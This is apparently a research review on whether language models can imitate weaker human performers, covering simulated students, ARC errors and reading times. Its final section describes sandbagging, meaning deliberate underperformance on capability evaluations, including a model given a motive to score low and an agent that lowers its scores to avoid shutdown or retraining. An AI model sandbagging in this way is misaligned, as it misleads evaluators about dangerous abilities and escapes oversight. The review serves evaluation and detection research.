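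Every prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. Some prompts also described a persona, a young, introverted person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games, compared with 36% without it. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games. In a later experiment with 15-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 with the same persona in 59% of games.

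*Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier and much larger game with similar results. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a character. When the partner was a model, players recognised it in only 60% of games.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won because they made mistakes the way a person would. But the experiments did not test this, since nobody gave a model and a person the same questions and compared their wrong answers. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often concerned the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). The persona also describes a manner rather than a level of ability, since a person can use slang and still be good at algebra.

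Even in manner, GPT-4.5 did not quite match people. Judges would have to guess between a person and a perfect imitation, so they would pick the imitation half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which means that it differed from the real people in ways that made it seem *more* human. Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges comparing a witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

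Judges were unusually accurate when they based their decision on a witness's lack of knowledge. One judge correctly picked the real person because the witness didn't know something that "any AI should know". Ignorance may therefore be harder for a model to imitate than style.

### Exam questions answered as a weak student

Li and colleagues tested whether models can imitate ignorance. They gave 21 models four sets of questions whose difficulty had been measured on real students. The sets came from the US medical licensing exam (667 questions), Cambridge English reading tests (793), and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test (1,338 and 1,385). Each model answered without a role, then as a weak, an average and a good student. For the medical exam, the weak-student prompt included "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency."

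The next table shows the accuracy of GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Test | No role | Weak student | Average student | Good student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 94.6% | 93.9% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Cambridge reading | 95.8% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| SAT mathematics | 92.4% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 92.3% |

Asking a model to play a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Compared with giving the model no role, accuracy fell in 47 of 84 comparisons (21 models on four tests), rose in 35 and stayed the same in two. The largest fall was 5.5 points, for the much older Llama2-13B on the medical questions.

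More recent models do no better. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), six models played Norwegian fifth-graders on a reading test. Real pupils got 69% of the answers right, while the models got between 96% and 99%. GPT-5.4 scored 97%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest. The paper also measures how far each set of results is from the real pupils' results, and random guessing came closer than any of the models.

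A model with scores this high makes too few errors to match a weak student's. Li and colleagues also tested whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. In the third of each test that was hardest for people, they counted the questions that over 90% of the models (at least 19 of the 21) answered correctly. They then compared the difficulty ranking based on the models' answers with the one for people, using a correlation in which 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

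| Test | Hardest third for people: solved by over 90% of models | Correlation between model and human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 70.4% | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 22.1% | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 25.5% | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 32.2% | 0.39 |

The correlation for the medical exam is low partly because the models made few mistakes. On about three quarters of its questions, over 90% of the models answered correctly, and item response theory has little basis for ranking questions that almost every test-taker gets right. Few questions were easy for people but hard for models. Among the third of questions that people found easiest, at most 1.3% were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

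A model might still play a weak student by working out the right answer and then estimating whether the student would have found it. To do this, it would need to predict what students find difficult. Li and colleagues gave the models each question with its correct answer and asked them to rate its difficulty. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulties. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' ratings tended to agree more with one another than with the students' results, and the stronger models underestimated the difficulty of most questions. A model's ratings also hardly predicted which questions it would get wrong itself.

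Averaging a model's ratings across the different roles did give a more accurate result than its rating without a role. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35 over all the models and from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise cancelling out in the average. They do not count the gain as successful role-playing, because no single role improved the ratings reliably.

Li and colleagues tested only short prompts, deliberately leaving the models to work out what a weak student is like. The prompts asked for a step-by-step answer and did not tell the model to get anything wrong, so a model might reasonably have answered as well as it could. Asking for a set score would be clearer. The researchers did not show the models examples of students' wrong answers or train any model on them, and they accept that either might work better.

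A prompt that lowers a model's score does not necessarily make it produce the mistakes a weaker person would make. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hayakawa and Saggion, who prompted models to answer reading questions like language learners. The prompts could reduce the models' performance, but they did not reliably reproduce the learners' pattern of errors.

### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a model trained to be good at nearly everything to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. Its mistakes tend to be superficial departures from an expert's reasoning rather than the result of a stable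 misconception.

They set three requirements for a simulated student, which the pupil who adds fractions wrongly can illustrate:

- The student applies the misconception wherever it is relevant. If 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, then 1/4 + 1/5 must be 2/9.
- The student's mistakes and explanations follow from what the student is supposed to know, and remain consistent over a whole conversation.
- Elsewhere, the student performs at the intended level. The pupil should still be able to add whole numbers, but should not solve the problem with algebra from a later school year.

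A random error fails the first two requirements, even if it lowers the score to the right level. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where a simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning it is not supposed to have, whether or not what it says is true.

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues want designers to publish an epistemic state specification, a statement of what the simulated student knows and can use at a given moment, where its errors come from, and how instruction changes it. They distinguish five levels:

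- E0: the designer leaves the student's knowledge undefined.
- E1: the student has a fixed set of skills or errors, which does not change.
- E2: the student's knowledge changes with an outside signal, such as the position in a curriculum.
- E3: an explicit and stable set of misconceptions or partial methods causes the errors.
- E4: the designer fits the student's knowledge, and the way it changes, to data from real learners.

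The one-line roles in Li and colleagues' study would count as E0. Yuan and colleagues offer an argument and a reporting standard, but no experiment showing that higher levels produce more lifelike students. Their claim that models cannot unknow things may also be stronger than the problem requires. A good teacher can play a pupil convincingly without forgetting any mathematics, as long as the teacher knows what pupils get wrong.

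### Simulated errors in Java programs

Models do better when the prompt tells them to make a mistake. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for wrong solutions to 37 introductory Java exercises. Each program had to run and contain exactly one logical error that a student might plausibly make. The researchers compared the results with 74,080 distinct faulty programs written by real students.

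The distance between two programs is the number of changes needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other. A large average distance between a model's own programs means that its attempts varied widely. A small distance to the nearest student program means that at least one student wrote something similar. The table gives both measures for a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its programs up to four times.

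| Model | Distance between its own programs | Distance to the nearest student program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 44.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 82.0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the widest range of programs, but these were the least like the students' work. On exercises with more student submissions, which the researchers took as a sign of difficulty, the models' programs were generally more varied and less like the students'.

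These distances cover the whole program, not just the mistake, so a model that makes a typical beginner's error in long, professional-looking code will seem far from any student's work. The distances are also not compared with the distance from one student's program to the nearest program by another student, so it is hard to say whether 16 is close.

Two annotators then examined 401 programs, about half by students and half by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which were which. They took 83.7% of Claude's programs for student work. Keramati and colleagues conclude that Claude's errors are functionally indistinguishable from real students' errors, but they do not report how often the annotators correctly identified the students' programs. If the annotators labelled nearly every program as student work, the 83.7% would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

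Their other judgements did differ between Claude and the students. Claude's mistakes averaged 4.27 on a five-point scale of plausibility and the students' 3.78, so the imitations again seemed more authentic than the real mistakes. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong "if" test, made up 46% of Claude's errors but 25% of the students'. None of the named categories fit 28% of the students' programs, compared with 7% of Claude's, often because several things had gone wrong at once or the whole approach was mistaken.

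Keramati and colleagues call the model an "idealized novice", one who makes clean, textbook mistakes. The instruction to include exactly one error must have contributed to this. They also cite a study by MacNeil and colleagues in which models did not produce a realistic mix of programming errors by default, but could when the prompt described common errors and how often students make them. Models can therefore write convincing examples of known misconceptions, at least if the prompt lists them.

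### Failing the right questions

In the Turing test and the Java study, the researchers decided an important part of the task in advance. In the first, they gave the model a persona that described how to write, and in the second, they told it to answer incorrectly. A model that stands in for a particular student must also work out which questions that student would get wrong and make the same mistakes.

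Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested this with online mathematics tutoring conversations between human tutors and middle-school students. A model read the first part of each conversation and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the real one. When the student had made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same error 2.2% of the time when told to behave like a student. Giving it a description of the student's personality or an example of a similar conversation raised this to about 3%. GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, did so only 0.9% of the time.

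Two much smaller Llama models did better after training on real students' messages, but still reproduced only 6.6% and 8.2% of the errors. They also wrote more like students. Real messages averaged about four words, while GPT-4.1's averaged about 11, even with an example conversation to copy.

GPT-4.1 reached 18.7% when its prompt included a summary of the student's behaviour throughout the conversation, including parts still to come. Even with this summary, it failed to match most of the student's errors. The highest possible figure is unknown because students' errors are partly random, and the same student might make a different one on another day.

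Prompted models did slightly better than the trained ones at matching whether the student's answer was right or wrong. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards correct answers, which were also the most common among the students. Move matching in chess has the same weakness.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each student. They began with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and trained it in two stages. The first used the pooled records of 100 or 200 people to teach it what students in a subject have in common. The second used one person's records (about 1,000 for a chess player, 153 for a mathematics student and 73 for a learner of English). They compared each student's model with GPT-5.4, whose prompt included a profile of the same student. In the table, 1 is a perfect match.

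| Subject | What has to match | GPT-5.4 with a prompt | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (30 players) | The move played | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| English writing (15 learners) | The rate and types of errors | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics (15 students) | The answer chosen out of four | 0.61 | 0.64 |

StudentSim's lead in chess is large, and it also beat Maia-2, which matched 45% of the moves. In one position where three players made three different moves, StudentSim predicted all three, while Maia-2 predicted the same move for each player. Training on individuals should add this ability to distinguish between players, though this is a single example that the researchers selected.

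The lead in mathematics is much less certain. The test had 66 questions for each of 15 students, so the difference is about 26 answers out of 990. Correct answers also count as matches, and they may account for much of GPT-5.4's score.

GPT-5.4's poor result in chess is surprising, since the much older GPT-3.5 beat Maia-2 in the test by Monroe and colleagues. The two tests used different positions and prompts, so their results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a language model may contain a good deal of knowledge about human play that it does not use when asked to imitate a particular player.

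Yang and colleagues also measured how well the simulated students respond to teaching. After reading a tutor's explanation of a mistake, StudentSim switched to the correct answer in 92% of the mathematics cases, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. This is useful for training an AI tutor, but it doesn't measure likeness, because the responses were compared with the correct answer rather than with what the real student did next. It would be unusual for a struggling student to understand nearly every explanation at once.

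StudentSim is a language model, but it succeeds by learning from records of what particular people did. Its results therefore support the third view at least as much as the fourth.

Another approach moves the decision about when to fail outside the language model. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), a map of the curriculum gives each piece of knowledge a probability that the student has mastered it. A calculation on this map determines whether the student answers a question correctly and, if not, which missing piece caused the failure. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* outlines a similar plan, in which a second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact and lets the first model use the fact with that probability.

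Both methods could produce a student whose gaps are consistent across questions, but how realistic those gaps are depends on where the probabilities come from. If a language model estimates them, it may repeat the errors that Li and colleagues found in models' ratings of difficulty. Better estimates will again require records of real students.

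## Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

The four views differ mainly on whether people and machines make the same mistakes. A single setting that makes a machine fail more often could make it fail like a weaker person only if people and machines fail on the same problems for the same reasons. The results for chess engines do not settle the question for language models, which learned from human writing and may have more in common with people than chess engines do.

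### Wrong answers to ARC puzzles

The best evidence of overlap comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the solver fills in the answer cell by cell instead of choosing from options, a wrong answer can reveal a good deal about the rule the solver used.

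In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,261 distinct wrong answers by people and 4,166 by language models. They left out probable slips, such as large grids with only one or two wrong cells. The models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, reason in writing before they answer. The researchers ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that changes how much the model writes before answering.

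Their method treats a wrong answer as the output of a slightly wrong program:

1. They start from a program that solves the puzzle, written in a small programming language for ARC. Its 160 operations include rotating a grid and recolouring an object.
2. A language model, Gemini, receives this program and the wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines that might produce that answer. It makes 15 attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight lines.
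3. A computer runs each changed program. The researchers keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, allowing for up to two differing cells in all but the smallest grids.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. A program that picks the rightmost shape instead of the least common one reproduces this mistake.

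The search reproduced 49% of people's wrong attempts and 52% to 63% of the models', depending on the model and the effort setting. On half of the puzzles, LeGris and colleagues also tried every one-line change, almost 17 million programs, but these reproduced only 26% of the human errors. Many wrong rules therefore differ from the right one in several places but still share most of its structure. The search can replace lines but not add any, so the errors it missed may come from more elaborate rules. They may also come from no consistent rule at all.

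Both people and models oversimplified. The programs behind their errors were shorter than the correct ones, even after the researchers subtracted the shortening that their method also produced for correct answers. Both also used rules that fit only some of the examples. The next table compares people and models on the 400 puzzles that both attempted.

| | Accuracy | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Reproduced errors whose rule fits only some examples |
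|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 | 14.7% |

As the effort fell, GPT-OSS's wrong rules became simpler and explained fewer of the examples, as one would expect if mistakes come from limited resources. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, which means accepting the first solution that seems good enough. When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones shown in 36% of cases and the last ones in 16%, as if people had found a rule early and stopped checking. But the puzzles' designers may have tended to put simple examples first, which could produce the same pattern.

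The table also suggests that no single effort setting would match people on every measure. People's rules fitted some of the examples about as often as GPT-OSS's did at medium effort, but people oversimplified about as much as GPT-OSS did at high effort. The oversimplification comparison is rough because different versions of Gemini reconstructed the human and machine errors.

People and GPT-OSS at medium effort made almost identical *kinds* of error. Relying on the wrong feature, as in the rightmost-shape example, accounted for 45.2% of people's reproduced errors and 45.7% of the model's. Leaving out steps accounted for 11.9% of people's and 10.8% of the model's, and applying the wrong transformation for 10.8% and 11.0%. This would be an excellent match by the looser standard of Gan and colleagues, which compares the proportions of different kinds of mistake.

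### Telling human errors from machine errors

On closer examination, the same errors differ between people and models. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether an error came from a person or a model, based on which operations the reconstructed program had gained or lost. They tested the classifiers on 56 puzzles that had errors from people and from every model setting.

The study's measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen machine error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human error on the same puzzle. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The supplement reports results for each setting separately, and the table gives the range over three types of classifier.

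| Compared with people | Accuracy | Machine errors available for training | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 197 | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 236 | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 714 | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 991 | 0.74–0.77 |

At lower effort, GPT-OSS's errors became easier to tell from people's. This may be partly because the classifiers had more errors to learn from, and LeGris and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to accuracy alone. Each figure is also uncertain by about 0.08 either way, because the test included only 144 human errors. Still, there is no sign that lowering the effort made the model's errors more like people's.

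The models' errors differed from people's in many small ways. Between 10% and 16% of the models' errors involved an extra piece of arithmetic, such as doubling a number, compared with about 5% of people's. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. The classifiers covered only errors that a short program could reproduce, and the remaining errors might differ more.

People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated with the models' at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models and settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since three of the four settings belong to the same model. But raising GPT-OSS's effort from low to high nearly tripled its accuracy and barely changed its correlation with people's success rates.

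LeGris and colleagues do not report how well two groups of people would agree with each other, so it is unclear how far 0.34 falls below the level of agreement between such groups. They also did not match the scores exactly. GPT-OSS scored 9 points below the human average at medium effort and 12 points above it at high effort.

No published study appears to have throttled a language model until it scored the same as a group of people and then compared their answers item by item. ARC would suit this test because its human answers are public. A researcher could look for an effort setting at which the model is about 60% accurate, then compare its error consistency with individual people to the error consistency between pairs of people.

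### Deep reasoning and shallow choices

A reasoning model's written deliberation looks like a record of how it decides. If it is, reducing that deliberation might affect the model the way thinking less affects a person. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use what they write. They had 27 models play each other at the same version of four-in-a-row that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each text into a search tree, a diagram of the moves and replies the model considered.

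Models that considered more moves won more games, and GPT-OSS-120B won more at high effort than at medium effort. But the advantage came from breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. Once the researchers took breadth into account, how far ahead a model looked made no measurable difference to its win rate. In their written reasoning, the models looked an average of 1.0 to 3.5 half-moves ahead, less than the fitted model's estimates for people, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.

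To find out whether the deeper parts of the tree influenced the choice, Chen, Li and colleagues compared several rules for predicting a model's move. All of them score positions by the same simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row:

- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best option.
- The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper in the tree.
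- A mixed rule gives a position the value (1 − γ) × (its own score) + γ × (the value of its best continuation). With γ = 0 it is the same as the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 the same as the full-tree rule.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model tested, and the best value of γ was always close to zero. When the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. But van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a rule with tree search predicted human players' moves better.

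The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed on 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered this only slightly, to between 2.1% and 3.7%. A paragraph about the move itself might repeat a conclusion that the model had reached by looking further ahead. But the results of the prediction rules, which do not depend on deleting text, also suggest that deeper analysis had little effect on the choice.

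Reasoning effort is therefore a poor substitute for human planning depth. When people improve at this game, they overlook less and plan further ahead, whereas a model given more reasoning effort seems to improve mainly by considering more alternatives. A throttled model would first consider fewer alternatives, and it could not lose much useful depth because it hardly used any. Like the models, the novices studied by Collins and colleagues seem to judge moves by their immediate effects. However, Chen, Li and colleagues did not compare the models' moves with people's, so this similar method may not produce similar mistakes.

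### Reading times and model size

Reading is the clearest case in which a weaker model is closer to people. As people read, they anticipate what comes next, and they spend longer on words they did not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

With base-2 logarithms, a word the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If a model's expectations are like a reader's, words with high surprisal should take longer to read.

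Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and eye movements from ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple facts such as a word's length and its place in the sentence. Then they added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved.

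In all three model families, the smallest model improved predictions of human reading times the most, and each larger one did worse. The larger models were too good at predicting the next word to resemble people. They gave too little surprisal to names, and to nouns and adjectives in general, so predictions based on them underestimated how long people would spend on these words. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorise sequences from more text than any person could read.

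*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), by the same researchers, reports that most models predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and did worse with further training. In the chess tests, by contrast, early copies of Leela matched people poorly. Leela learns nothing from human games, whereas even a barely trained language model has begun to learn which words people commonly use.

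Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch to differences in long-term and short-term memory. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by age 12, while the model Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion. In a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born, such a model expects "Tupelo", but many readers don't know the town and will be surprised by it. Short-term memory also differs, because a model can recall the exact word from thousands of words earlier and people cannot.

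If this is right, limiting a model's memory should make it match human readers better, but the evidence is mixed. Oh and Linzen list several studies in which models matched readers better when the models relied more on recent words, and one in which humanlike forgetting made the match worse. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026), giving GPT-2 more of the preceding text generally improved its predictions, although less was sometimes better when the amount was already small.

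Michaelov and Levy propose a simpler explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). People usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, which is hardly enough time to work out the full meaning of everything before it. Their expectations may therefore depend largely on how common a word is and which word came just before it. Language models learn these simple statistics first and more complex ones later. Across copies of several models saved during training, the models generally matched people's reading times best when their predictions were closest to the simple statistics.

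Later studies have found exceptions to the advantage of small models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same text and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much each model, late in training, improved predictions of total reading time. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the sets differ in size.

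| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was best for the novel, but a small model, though not the smallest, was best for each of the other two texts. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* found that the second-smallest GPT-2 consistently beat the smallest on OneStop, a large set of English reading data released in 2025. The right amount of throttling therefore depends on the text, and perhaps on the reader.

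Another response is that large models contain humanlike expectations that do not appear in their final output. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can work out what each layer would predict. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), Kuribayashi and colleagues examined 30 models this way and found that the middle layers fitted people's reading times better than the last one. However, they chose the best layer for each set of data and tested it on the same data, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that earlier layers suited quick measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while deeper layers suited slower ones, and no single layer matched every measure.

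*Beetle* (2026) introduces small bilingual models and tests how well they predict the reading times of weaker readers, in this case people reading in a second language. The small models predicted reading times better than larger multilingual models for every language pair except the one with Italian. They differ from the larger models in the languages they learned as well as in size, so the result does not show that weakening a large model would improve its predictions.

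Reading times also do not measure mistakes. A model can expect roughly the same words as a person and still misunderstand different sentences. "The old man the boat" is a correct sentence in which "man" is a verb, and most readers have to stop and start again. Oh and Linzen note that language models predict only mild difficulty with such sentences, possibly because they can track several interpretations at once. Reducing training brings a model's vocabulary and factual knowledge closer to a reader's, but it does not make the model get confused in the way a reader does.

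### Mistakes that models share with one another

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two difficult tests and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and differences in question difficulty explained little of it.

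Goel and colleagues do not explain why this happens. Similar training data could be part of the reason. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* suggests this explanation for its own finding that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Goel and colleagues did not compare the models' mistakes with people's.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of everyday common-sense questions with hidden traps, seems to contradict the trend. The five pairs of models that most often failed the same questions were all pairs of weaker models. But the study measures the share of questions that both models failed, which is naturally larger for weaker models. If two models' failures are unrelated, they will both fail a quarter of the questions when each fails half, but only one in a hundred when each fails a tenth.

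In earlier work on computer vision, machines agreed with each other more than with people. Geirhos and colleagues showed the same pictures to 16 image-recognition networks and to people, who saw each one for a fifth of a second. Some were ordinary photographs, while others were silhouettes, outlines, or objects covered with the texture of something else. On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero, about the level expected by chance, for the outlines and the altered textures.

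According to Goel and colleagues, Geirhos and others followed up that 2020 result in 2021 and found that networks trained on much more data had begun to make more humanlike mistakes. So in vision, more training reduced the gap between human and machine errors, the opposite of what happened with reading times. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that, when describing a scene, recent models that handle both pictures and text rarely leave out relevant objects they have recognised, a common fault in earlier models.

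### Failures on easy questions

If machines failed in the same order as people, a model that solved hard questions would rarely miss easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models of the time generally did better on questions that people found easy. But even the larger models, with more training in following instructions, made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these were individual examples and not a measurement.

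Models have improved a great deal since then, and such failures are now rare on standard exams. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the mismatch came mostly from questions that are hard for students and easy for models.

Models still fail easy questions when the task is less familiar. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles that restrict which letters a word may contain. Over 80% of human solvers found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92% of the time, despite clearly knowing the words. The models agreed more with one another about which puzzles were difficult than any of them did with people, though the study measured the two kinds of agreement slightly differently. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in marking schoolwork, where models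 can struggle with answers that human markers score consistently.

Throttling can't fix such gaps because it only removes abilities. A weak human solver would probably still find "papa". A model throttled to the same score would still miss it, along with some harder words it used to find.

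## Whether a deliberately lowered score can be told from real weakness

An evaluator who sees a low score on a safety test usually wants to know whether the model really lacks the ability, not whether its mistakes look human, so the relevant comparison is with a naturally weaker model.

### Why evaluators fear sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that hides such an ability could reach the public with too few safeguards. A model might sandbag to pursue its own goal, or a malicious developer might train it to underperform. A developer could also hide a dangerous ability by accident while trying to remove it.

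Much of the research on this problem builds on *AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues. According to Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the paper showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. It also proposed detecting this by looking at how a model's accuracy changes with the difficulty of the questions.

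*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment that gives a model a motive to score low on purpose. The model is told that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that models with more than ten correct answers will have their ability to sabotage research removed. The paper points out that such sandbagging is harder to detect than many other kinds of misbehaviour, because a score can only be judged too low by comparing it with the model's true ability, which may be unknown.

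*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models when a rational agent would deliberately lower its test score. The hypothetical agent takes 50 consecutive tests and chooses one of five actions in each. The five actions' average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. The agent prefers dangerous actions, which also raise its score. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it can do as it likes for some time.

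With a threshold of 1,000, the agent's best plan was to take its favourite action for five to ten rounds and then mix in safer ones. With a threshold of 200, it had to switch to the safest action sooner and take it more consistently. The longer the agent expects to be free after release, the more it gives up during the tests.

Dyer and colleagues then tried to tell this agent from an incompetent one that always takes the safest action. They compared how likely each agent was to produce a given series of scores. In simulations with a threshold of 500, this comparison separated the two almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100, it became almost useless when the sandbagging agent expected a long enough period of freedom. If only a very low score will pass, a sandbagging agent has to behave almost exactly like an incompetent one, so their scores differ little.

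### Reaching a requested score

Real language models are clumsier than this ideal agent. In a November 2026 study, Gan and colleagues compared their throttled model with the smaller one on 1,985 items: 495 mathematics problems, 499 programming tasks, 492 multiple-choice reasoning questions and 499 tasks in which the model has to call a software tool.

They call a lowered score believable if the model reaches the requested score, loses accuracy on hard and easy questions in the same proportions as the weaker model, and makes a similar mix of errors. They count errors only on items the unthrottled model gets right, so that each error reflects an ability the model has but did not show.

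The next table shows accuracy on the reasoning questions. The first column gives the requested score as a share of the normal score. For the last column, the researchers set the multiplier of the trained add-on instead of asking the model to do badly.

| Score requested | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
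| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% | 35.6% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% | – | – |
| 20% | 1.2% | – | – | 23.7% |

With the add-on, the model missed the 80% and 60% targets by an average of 1.9 percentage points on questions that Gan and colleagues had not used to choose the setting. Prompting did not give this control. When asked for 60% of its normal score, Claude Opus 5 still answered 98% of the questions correctly, and when asked for 20%, it answered 1.2% correctly.

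The sudden drop may come from how the researchers posed the questions. They asked each question separately and told the model to decide each time whether to answer correctly. A model that cannot keep count across questions might do whatever is more likely to be required, answering correctly whenever the target score is above half and incorrectly whenever it is below. This is close to what Claude and Gemini did, but Gan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

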